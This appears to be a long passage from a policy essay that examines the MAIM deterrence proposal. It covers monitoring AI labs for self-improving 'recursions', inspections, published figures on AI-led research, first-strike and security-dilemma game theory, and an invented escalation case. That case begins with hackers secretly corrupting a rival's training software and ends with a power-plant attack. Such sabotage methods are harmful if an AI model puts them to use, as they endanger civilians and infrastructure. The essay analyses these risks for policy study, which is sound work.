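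Rapid AI progress makes the judgement harder. A government that sees signs of an imminent breakthrough can wait to learn more, perhaps too long, or attack on the information it has. Arnold doubts that espionage and inspections could keep up with a takeoff lasting hours or days. There are also many places to watch, since he counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each spread to some degree over several sites. He thinks China can monitor American laboratories more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese laboratories work closely with a state that has few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese firms reveal a good deal by releasing models openly, but they can choose what to release.

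The last difficulty is that the target will react to being watched. A spy measuring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods, and may be doing both, so each side has reason to tighten its secrecy. Arnold also expects disinformation, since a state that fears sabotage would like its rivals to think it is behind.

False positives are a particular danger when recursions are rare. In an invented example, a state judges 1,000 projects over time, of which 50 are recursions. Its analysts raise the alarm for 80% of the recursions and 10% of the harmless projects. That gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of the alarms are false even though the analysts are usually right. The state could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more recursions. A government that fears domination more than war may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.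 According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief could trigger an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such errors are a risk in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. If so, the case for MAIM depends on whether its measures would make these errors less common. Inspection is the most important of those measures.

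### Can states get the inspections they need?

Abecassis thinks MAIM's plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state has to say what would trigger the sabotage. If the trigger is a recursion, and only inspectors could detect one, the state needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to win them.

Abecassis suggests that one way around this problem is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as ordinary datacenters or targets outside the AI industry. The demand would then be "let us in, or lose something else you value". He says this appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and thinks anything learned through coerced inspections would need careful checking.

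A less drastic option is for a state to tie its threat to something it can already see. Khoja's example of a large underground datacenter fits, because satellites can spot the construction even if nobody knows what the building is for. Refusing an inspection is also easy to observe. Such threats avoid the circle, but they punish secrecy and hardening, which a government may want for innocent reasons such as protecting its companies from thieves. They also would not be triggered by a recursion in an ordinary datacenter that nobody had thought to inspect.

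Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to become more open for their own benefit, because a state with nothing to hide can reduce the risk of sabotage by proving it. This seems right, but the main obstacle is that an inspector who can confirm what a project is doing can usually also learn how it is done. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is complying, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds they were meant to guard.

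### Has anyone crossed the red line?

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced an index of AI's share of its research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company means the index to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, which is very nearly MAIM's red line.

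The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

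Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The trend is steep enough that moderate errors would not erase it, but the exact share is less reliable.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar disclosure that month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people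 still chose the research priorities.

By MAIM's definition, then, neither company had reported a recursion. It is less clear how much faster their research was going. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, infers from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report on a model released in September, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings could be true, since a researcher who does twice as much work may still have to wait for computing power.

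### What a foreign intelligence service could conclude

A Chinese analyst who believed these figures could reasonably advise against an attack in September 2026. But the share of work led by AI had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and the analyst would have trouble saying when the advice should change. On Epoch's scale, a company could go from 26% to nearly 100% at AL4 without any work counting as fully autonomous, as long as somebody continued to supervise. If the supervisor did little more than approve results, research might go almost as fast as in a recursion. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also a system that works "under human supervision". Salami slicing could therefore happen even if the company reported every step, because no single step would cross the line.

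METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that the evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other complaints, METR said the section overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A state that waits for full automation before acting might therefore find its rival already too far ahead.

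A foreign intelligence service could try to improve on the published figures by stealing the records behind them. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies. Anthropic built its index partly from Slack messages, so a service that could read them could attempt a similar measurement. It would still have to judge how much human direction each task had received, which is hard even for Anthropic.

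Watching datacenters from outside would probably reveal less. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work (training in which a model learns from rewards) that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. A rival measuring the chips' electricity use or heat would have seen little change, even though their use had changed substantially. It could just as easily miss a shift of computing power towards a dangerous model.

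The remaining evidence is what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. If reporting a large speed-up could bring sabotage, companies would also have a motive to report a smaller one or stop publishing.

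Independent checks could help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. They could see far more than a satellite can, and the plan shows that a company may accept close scrutiny without a foreign threat of sabotage. But such access would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluators and believed that no secret project existed elsewhere.

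### When does ambiguity help?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are asking for more precision and speed than deterrence needs. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If the recursion proved too late a point to draw the line, the same inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. The longer timescale weakens Arnold's argument about a takeoff lasting hours. It helps less with a gradual approach, because the time is counted from the start of the recursion and the rival may not notice for a while. If a recursion took six months and a rival recognised it after four, the rival would have two months to choose a response and make it work.

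They also defend inexact red lines by comparing them with law. A threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but laws often use undefined words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour, while tax law, which tries to be precise, is fragile. The comparison overlooks the role of courts, where a judge hears both sides, decides after the event what was reasonable, and issues a ruling that binds them. Under MAIM, each state would judge its rival before any harm had occurred, using evidence that the rival had tried to hide.

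Their example of cyberattacks on the American power grid suggests when ambiguity works. A large blackout is easy to see, and one government decides how to answer it. A rival that does not know exactly how much damage would provoke a response has reason to stay well below any likely threshold. The United States loses little by not fixing that threshold in advance, since it can judge the damage after an attack. But a recursion may cause no visible harm until it is too late to stop it, so a state trying to deter one cannot wait for damage before deciding whether to act.

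The continuing talks that Hendrycks and Khoja want could make the line more precise. A line such as "no more than half of your research at AL4 without inspections" would be far easier to discuss than "no bid for dominance", though the two sides would have to agree on how to measure it. They would also have to meet often, because Anthropic's whole rise from under 1% to 26% could have happened between two annual summits.

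Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks failed, the target would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This requires the target to recognise the sabotage, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends cyberattacks that leave few signs and notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. A developer that blamed a failed run on a software bug would not learn that it had crossed a line.

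Ambiguity is a bigger problem when several states are deterring, because each may interpret the same vague line differently. Suppose three states watch one project. As before, each has an 80% chance of recognising a recursion and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for one, and their errors are independent.

| Who must be convinced before an attack | A recursion triggers an attack | A harmless project triggers an attack |
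|---|---|---|
| One state, acting alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three states | 99% | 27% |
| All three states | 51% | 0.1% |

If any state may act on its own judgement, the most nervous one effectively sets the line, and a harmless project faces nearly three times the risk it would face from a single rival. If all must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the coalition misses about half of the recursions. Real allies share intelligence and would often make the same mistakes, so both results would be closer to those of a single state. But even allies with the same facts could disagree about whether a rival had crossed a vague line, and a reluctant government could always say it had not.

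States that had to act together would therefore need a more exact line than a state acting alone would. They could agree on the line privately and stay vague in public, so that the target could not work safely just below it. But the target would then have to guess what to avoid, and might conclude that only giving up advanced AI would keep it safe.

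## Does threatening sabotage tempt a rival to strike first or speed up?

The target of a sabotage threat has options besides giving in or carrying on and risking the attack. It could attack the rival's means of sabotage before the rival uses them. It could work faster and in secret to finish before the rival notices. Or it could protect its datacenters, but the rival might see this as the start of a bid for dominance and respond with the attack the target feared.

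Mazarr recalls that the commentary he wrote with his fellow RAND critics Rehman and Mueller predicted each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could know when the moment of danger had come. They thought the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The phrase covers several dangers with different causes, and a measure that reduces one may not reduce another.

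### The fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is, so each has a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

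An invented example shows when the fear is enough to start a war. Two states, A and B, can each attack the other's means of sabotage, and each must choose whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −20 |
| A strikes | −20, −50 | −40, −40 |

Both do best if both wait. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, since it would lose 20 units by striking and none by waiting. If A is sure that B will strike, A should also strike, and lose 40 units instead of 50. Let *r* be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. A's average loss is 50*r* if it waits and 20 × (1 − *r*) + 40*r*, or 20 + 20*r*, if it strikes. A therefore loses less on average by striking if *r* is above 2/3.

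A threshold of 2/3 is fairly reassuring, because A would have to be quite confident that an attack was coming. But the threshold falls as the loss from a surprise attack grows. If a state that waited while the other struck would lose 100 units instead of 50, striking would be the better choice once *r* rose above 1/4. MAIM could increase the loss in this way, because a state that lost its means of sabotage would have no good way to stop its rival from building superintelligence. Deniability also lowers the threshold. If the loss from a surprise attack stayed at 50 units, but A could strike a waiting rival so discreetly that it lost only 5 units instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

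Suspicion can also build on itself. Suppose A would lose 100 in a surprise strike and sees a 15% chance that B will strike through simple misjudgement. That is below the 25% threshold for striking first, so A should wait. But B may have the same worry about A, and A may see a further 15% chance that B will strike out of fear alone. The total is now 30%, so A should strike, although both states would have been content to wait. If A would lose only 50 in a surprise strike, a 30% chance would be far too low to justify striking first.

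How well this describes AI sabotage depends on whether a first strike can disarm the other side. In Schelling's story, the dead burglar can't shoot back. But destroying a rival's datacenter doesn't remove the hackers and missiles that threaten one's own, so a state that wanted to protect its AI project would have to attack those instead. A surprise attack could plausibly destroy missile launchers, but it would be less likely to stop hackers, who can move to another building.

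When the threat relies on malicious code hidden in a datacenter, the state that made the threat is mostly the one tempted to strike early, because the datacenter's owner could find and delete the code. If American engineers are about to replace the software in a datacenter where China has planted code, Chinese officials have to use the code within days or lose it, whether or not the Americans have crossed any red line.

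Better AI could bring the problem closer to Schelling's version. If a country's best cyberweapon were an AI model running in the same datacenters as the project its rival feared, the rival could stop the project and disable the weapon in one attack. Each side would then have much more to lose by waiting.

### Finishing before the attack comes

A threat of sabotage works only while the AI project is unfinished. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to prevent the attack, and so can nullify its rival's MAIM strategy. If the leading state thinks it can finish before an attack, the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

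If a rival has a 10% chance each month of discovering a project and stopping it, a twelve-month project has a 28% chance of being completed. Finishing the work in six months raises that chance to 53%. Keeping the original schedule but halving the monthly risk through secrecy raises it to 54%. A threat of sabotage that works this way therefore gives developers a reason to speed up and to hide their work.

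The result changes if haste is easy to see. If working at double speed also doubled the monthly risk to 20%, the six-month project would have a 26% chance of surviving, slightly less than the slow one. This is a reason to aim the threat at the intelligence recursion, as MAIM does, since that is the fastest route. But this works only if rivals can see the recursion, which would be very hard. If they can't, the threat mainly encourages developers to use recursion secretly.

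Haste brings dangers besides sabotage, and Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how serious they are. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable, because it would give everyone similar expectations.

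Kreps's argument is not very reassuring about secret racing, however. A state trying to outrun sabotage would move fast without being transparent. Its rivals' uncertainty would end sooner, but until then they would know less, and they would have less time to correct a mistake. The racing state would also be reluctant to pause for safety tests, since each month of testing would give others another month to stop the project.

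### When protection looks like aggression

A government that fears sabotage would normally try to protect its AI projects, but under MAIM heavy protection is itself a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its project while ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe, or at least makes it feel so. The dilemma is worse when the same measure can serve peaceful or aggressive purposes, and datacenter owners have many peaceful reasons to protect their sites. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had sent drones against Amazon's datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, three days after the United States and Israel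 began bombing Iran. According to the report, this was the first deliberate military attack on private datacenters. Any company with a datacenter within range of hostile drones now has a peaceful reason to fortify it.

A hardened site is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance when other projects harden their sites too. In a hypothetical case, 10% of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and 90% of those bids harden their sites. If only 10% of the other projects do the same, a hardened site has a 50% chance of being a bid for dominance. If drone attacks persuade 60% of the others to harden theirs, the chance falls to about 14%. An analyst who still assumed 50% would badly overestimate the danger.

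The arithmetic can also support MAIM. If states agreed to leave their datacenters exposed, few innocent projects would harden theirs, so hardening would be good grounds for suspicion. But innocent owners would have to accept a real risk of attack by terrorists and by states outside the agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival that hardens its sites *and* refuses to explain itself. An innocent owner could therefore try to avoid suspicion by letting inspectors into its hardened sites. Inspections would establish what the project was doing now, but the opposing government would still lose its ability to stop the project later. If its security depended on that ability, it might object to the hardening whatever the inspectors found.

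### Does MAIM reverse the logic of nuclear deterrence?

Mazarr argues more broadly that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He thinks nuclear peace held because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Each kept weapons that would survive an attack, so neither had to act early for fear of losing them. He admits that both looked for ways out of this condition, with weapons and plans suited to a first strike, but says senior leaders always recognised that a large-scale nuclear attack would be futile. MAIM, in contrast, makes the early strike a standing part of the system.

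In the two-state example, if enough of A's forces survived a surprise attack to hit back, A might lose 40 units, the same as when both sides strike. Striking first would then never be better than waiting, even if A were certain that B was about to attack. MAIM as proposed does nothing to reduce A's losses from a surprise attack in this way.

Defenders of MAIM answer such comparisons by saying that it is preemption and should not have to meet the standards of retaliation. That is a fair defence against the charge of a bad analogy, but Mazarr is making a claim about consequences, which don't depend on what the arrangement is called. Under MAD, a nervous government can wait to see whether an alarm is false, whereas under MAIM it may lose the chance to act at all if it waits.

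The Cold War does not settle whether states should harden AI datacenters. Hardened missile silos were stabilising, because a state whose missiles would survive an attack had no need to launch them in a hurry. Missile defences could be destabilising, because a country that could shield its cities might attack without fearing retaliation, and the superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, modelled on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, in effect treats an AI datacenter like a missile in its silo, while MAIM treats it more like a city that each side must leave exposed.

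Whether a hardened datacenter is more like a missile silo or a missile shield depends on what it can produce. If it can't produce dominance, hardening it only removes a tempting target, as with a silo, and Frelinger and Mueller are right. If it can, making it impossible to attack has much the same effect as building a perfect missile shield. The two governments may disagree about which case applies, with the owner believing the first and its rival the second.

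### Why a falling power might attack first

Schelling's householder and burglar could both go home if each were sure that the other wouldn't shoot. Preventive war has a different cause, which such reassurance doesn't remove. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different kinds of war.

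Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 units now and another 300 later. Each would lose 20 units in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. They are evenly matched today, so A can expect 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180 units from fighting now.

But B is about to build a superintelligence, after which A would win a war only 5% of the time. A could then expect to win 0.05 × 300 = 15 units by fighting, which is less than the war would cost it, so its threat to fight would be empty and B could keep all 300. B would gladly promise A half of everything to come, but A has no reason to believe it, and B can hand over at most 100 units before the shift. A expects 180 from fighting now, so it goes to war, even though the war destroys 40 units the two could have shared.

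A smaller shift would allow a settlement. If A still expected to win one war in three, it could get 80 units by fighting later, so B would have to leave it at least that much. Together with the 100 units B can offer today, that makes 180, just enough to keep the peace. So if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, states can bargain their way through it much more easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger and argue that it supports their position. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, a datacenter that is vulnerable to sabotage helps prevent war by giving a frightened government a less drastic option. It also helps with the commitment problem, since others don't have to trust the builder if they can still stop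 it. This seems to me the best argument for mutual vulnerability, but it assumes that sabotage would remain a substitute for war and not become its first stage.

### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon questioned whether AI would shift power enough to justify a war. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. It would not let a state reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces in a "splendid first strike" if the rival had positioned them sensibly. It also would not provide a perfect defence against the missiles that remained.

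Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because an attack on a whole nuclear arsenal is extremely complicated and nobody can test it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If a country has 200 warheads, a surprise attack that destroys 95% of them still leaves 10, enough to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

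If Fearon is right, China and Russia have much less reason for a preventive attack, because an American superintelligence would not leave them helpless. In the example, A's position would never fall as far as 5%. But the argument does not directly reassure states without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear arsenal does not protect against an AI system that its builders have lost control of. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to spread subversion on a large scale.

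Karl Mueller, whose chapter in the same collection is mainly about averting attacks on AI projects, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real capabilities. A government that fears its rival is close to a disarming first strike may attack even if no such strike is possible. Brundage writes that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

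Fearon's point about testing gives a leader good reason not to attempt a disarming strike, since no one can be sure it would work. But the leader on the other side cannot be sure it would fail. Fearon's argument might reassure a cautious government, but a frightened one could accept every step of it and still wonder whether a machine smarter than any human would find something he had missed.

### An American think tank considers strikes

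This debate moved closer to practical planning on 27 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

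Stokes's summary recommendations call for a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI, preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. They do not include bombing, but Stokes treats military strikes as one of the options. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs carry the most risk of escalation. 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report, adds that he wants American defence and intelligence agencies to start assessing what they would need to know before such a strike.

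The proposal is odd coming from a paper so cautious about AGI. CNAS says that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that China's AI community does not treat it as the guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does. If an analyst with these doubts still thinks the United States should study when to intervene, a government with fewer doubts might go further. This fits Mueller's view that fear of AGI could be dangerous even if the technology disappointed.

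Chinese media reacted angrily to a US think tank paper that discussed striking China's data centers. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a Communist Party newspaper, called the idea "a dangerous delusion" and said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It noted that Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, had later worked in the White House, and warned that extreme ideas might enter official policy by the same route. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, objected that the paper used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The video report's headline attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety.

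Newspaper commentary is poor evidence of what Chinese military planners believe. Global Times said that China would "not let this fantasy succeed", which could mean anything from diplomacy to better air defences. Still, the episode shows how preparing for sabotage might affect the other side's estimate of *r*, the chance of an attack. Headlines reported a recommendation to hold an exercise as a proposal to bomb. A Chinese official who read only the headlines would have had reason to raise the estimate and perhaps recommend hardening a few datacenters.

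TechRadar asked whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American datacenters. "Superintelligence Strategy" does not avoid that implication, but the American public seems less likely to accept it.

### Does the race cause these dangers anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of racing to superintelligence. Poor intelligence about a rival's progress, premature attacks and sudden breakthroughs would raise the odds of war even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think rational states could not avoid escalation without cooperative measures. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They apply those words to the bid for dominance instead, and see the threat as self-defence that preserves some balance of power.

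They are right about the commitment problem. A state that expects to become helpless has a motive for preventive war with or without a theory of deterrence, and a Washington think tank was studying strikes before any government had announced it was following MAIM. On this point, the fair comparison is between MAIM and an unregulated race. Agreed escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines would probably make such a race less dangerous.

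The reply is better on secret racing than on the other two ways the threat could backfire. Competitors would hurry and hide some of their work anyway, if only to beat each other, and inspections directly counter secrecy. But the threat of sabotage gives them another reason to hide, and that reason is strongest before the inspectors arrive.

The reply is weaker on hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja can say that a government afraid of superintelligence would worry about a rival's bunkers under any doctrine, and they warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic. But they also recommend treating hardening as an escalation. That rule would help if both sides accepted it, though even American analysts disagree about it, and some at RAND are advising the government to harden. If Washington followed RAND's advice and Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, China would see American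 hardening as a provocation, while the United States would consider it a sensible precaution.

The reply says little about attacks on the means of sabotage. Talks might lower *r* by persuading each side that the other was less likely to strike, but they would not reduce the loss from a surprise attack. The advice to improve American cyberattack capabilities also gives a rival more to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military cyber commands prepare such attacks anyway, as part of their job. That may be so, but it is a reason to add a measure to MAIM that its authors have not proposed. States could disperse their means of sabotage and keep them away from their main AI projects, so that no single attack could both stop a project and disarm its owner. This would make waiting safer for both sides.

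Governments could start making threats at once, without a treaty, but inspections might take years to negotiate. In the meantime, each side would have the extra reasons to hide and to strike early, without inspectors who could reassure it.

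## How could limited sabotage grow into a wider war?

A war over AI would more likely start with an act of sabotage that seemed too small to cause a war than with a missile strike. The conflict would probably then grow through several responses, each of which seemed reasonable to the government making it.

### An invented case

Suppose an American company is training a model, and Chinese intelligence expects the company to use it for an intelligence recursion. Chinese hackers alter the training software so that the model learns more slowly. Their government wants to gain about six months and hopes nobody will notice.

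After three weeks the company's engineers notice that the results are poor, but they don't know why. Beijing doesn't know that they are investigating. The company has to decide whether to treat the problem as a bug and restart from an earlier copy, or to call the government. A quiet restart would prevent an immediate crisis, but the Americans still wouldn't know that anyone objected to the project, so Beijing might soon try something they couldn't miss.

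In this case the engineers find the altered code and call the government. Intelligence agencies trace it to China with about 75% confidence. The president can accuse Beijing in public, complain in private or wait for better evidence. Beijing doesn't know how much Washington can prove. A private complaint makes it easiest for both sides to stop, because Beijing could explain what alarmed it and Washington could offer an inspection. But explaining would mean admitting the sabotage, and Chinese officials fear that Washington would use the admission to justify retaliation, so they deny everything. Then the story leaks, and members of Congress demand a response.

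The president responds by ordering American hackers to spoil a Chinese training run, and he considers the two sides even, but Beijing does not. If the United States was six months ahead, the Chinese attack erased its lead and the American reply restored it. China is back in the position it thought dangerous enough to justify sabotage, and it cannot tell whether Washington wanted to punish the attack or win the race. The exchange could still stop if the president offered to slow the American project, but he would have trouble justifying a concession to a country that had just attacked the United States.

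Chinese officials want to repeat their first operation, but the company has closed off the access they used. They can still get into the control systems of a power plant that they know supplies both the datacenter and a city. They attack the plant, expecting backup generators to protect the hospitals, but the generators fail at one hospital and eleven patients die. The officials thought they were making a slightly stronger attack on the same project, but Americans see an attack on civilians. Building the datacenter in a remote location, as Hendrycks advises, would have made this step much less dangerous.

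The president must now decide whether to use force without knowing whether the blackout is a limited act or the start of something larger. *Red Kraken* describes the same difficulty in a wargame run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. AI agents carry out a Chinese cyber campaign against American ports, and American leaders have to work out whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. In the invented case, the president tries to show restraint by ordering a missile strike on a single building, the one where the hackers worked. But Chinese commanders see missiles approaching the mainland and do not know how many will follow. Fear of nuclear war could still stop both governments, but by this point each would have to explain to its public why it was leaving the other's latest attack unanswered.

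None of these steps is inevitable. If each of the four steps from discovery to the use of force had a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. A government might accept that risk once if it thought its survival was at stake.

### Why delay leads to more sabotage

One act of sabotage may not be enough. If the threat of sabotage fails to deter a rival, and each act delays it by only six months, a three-year delay takes six acts. If each has a 6% chance of leading to the use of force, the chance that at least one does is nearly one in three.

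That figure treats the attacks as independent, but they would not be. The two governments might get used to sabotaging each other and react less strongly, or each attack might leave the victim less patient. In either case the victim would learn from each attack, so the second might gain four months and the third only two. The attacker would then need new methods or new targets, such as the power supply, the chip factories or the engineers.

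Eventually the attacker may decide that it cannot make the project fail and can only do enough harm to persuade the target to give it up. Its policy would then have shifted from denial to punishment, and it would look to attack whatever the target values most, which is probably not a datacenter.

The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM, roughly followed this path from sabotage to war. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges around 2010, and Iran installed more. Over the next decade assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and explosions damaged the Natanz enrichment plant in 2020 and 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in 2026 they went to war with Iran again. Sabotage was not the only cause, since these countries had many other quarrels, and it may well have postponed the bombing by years.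 But the delays did not last, and the attackers turned to harsher methods, partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter them. The United States and China would not have that advantage against each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja would probably call some of this escalation useful as a signal to a state determined to keep racing. But the target sees only the attacks, so it can't tell whether a government that moves from attacking a training run to attacking a power plant is following a careful plan or reacting because its first method stopped working.

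### Do cyberattacks usually escalate?

The invented case makes escalation look easier than most research on cyberattacks suggests. In "Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains" (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment that asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on their country by different means. People were less willing to support responding with force to a cyberattack, even when they thought it did comparable damage. If presidents feel the same way, China would take a much smaller risk by hacking a datacenter than by bombing it. However, the respondents were members of the public judging a single hypothetical attack, so their answers may not predict how a president would respond to the third attack in a year.

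Schneider has also reviewed a series of war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six games, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks. This is good evidence of restraint, but it is a problem for MAIM, which assumes that governments will launch such attacks in peacetime. The players seem to have held back partly because they feared escalation, which the survey suggests is less likely than they thought.

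"What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?" (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, describes other experiments, in which cyber operations often gave players a way to respond without escalating. The experiments combined surveys with simulated crises between rival states, and players chose from diplomatic, economic, military and cyber responses. President Trump seems to have used a cyber operation to avoid escalation in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. He called off air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

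Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyberattacks tend not to escalate into wider conflict in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). Serious cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, so a government often cannot respond quickly with one. Their effects tend to be limited and hard to predict, so they are poorly suited to raising pressure by a chosen amount. And because they are usually secret, the victim can decline to respond without losing face.

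Some of this would still hold for AI sabotage. Slow preparation would give the two governments in the invented case weeks to talk between attacks. Secrecy would help too, as long as nobody leaked. But limited effects are less reassuring in a race where a few months might decide the outcome. Preparation may also get faster if AI agents can plan and adapt attacks by themselves. In Red Kraken, the American team protected the major transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed, and the attacking agents adapted.

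The larger problem is that the record consists mostly of attacks that governments chose because they did not expect a violent response. It shows that governments are good at staying below the level that provokes war. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and a maiming attack would have to go above it to stop a project that a great power considered vital. No government in these cases believed that doing nothing would leave it permanently at a rival's mercy. That belief might make an attacker continue after a warning that would normally stop it, or make the target respond to an attack it would normally ignore.

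RAND designed its Breakwater game to study players' beliefs about AI, which surveys and ordinary cyber wargames treat as secondary or leave out.

### Does it matter who did it?

In the invented case, 75% confidence was enough for the president to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think attribution will get harder as AI improves, because an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and ways of communicating. They also ask whom a state should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even anonymous sabotage can deter.

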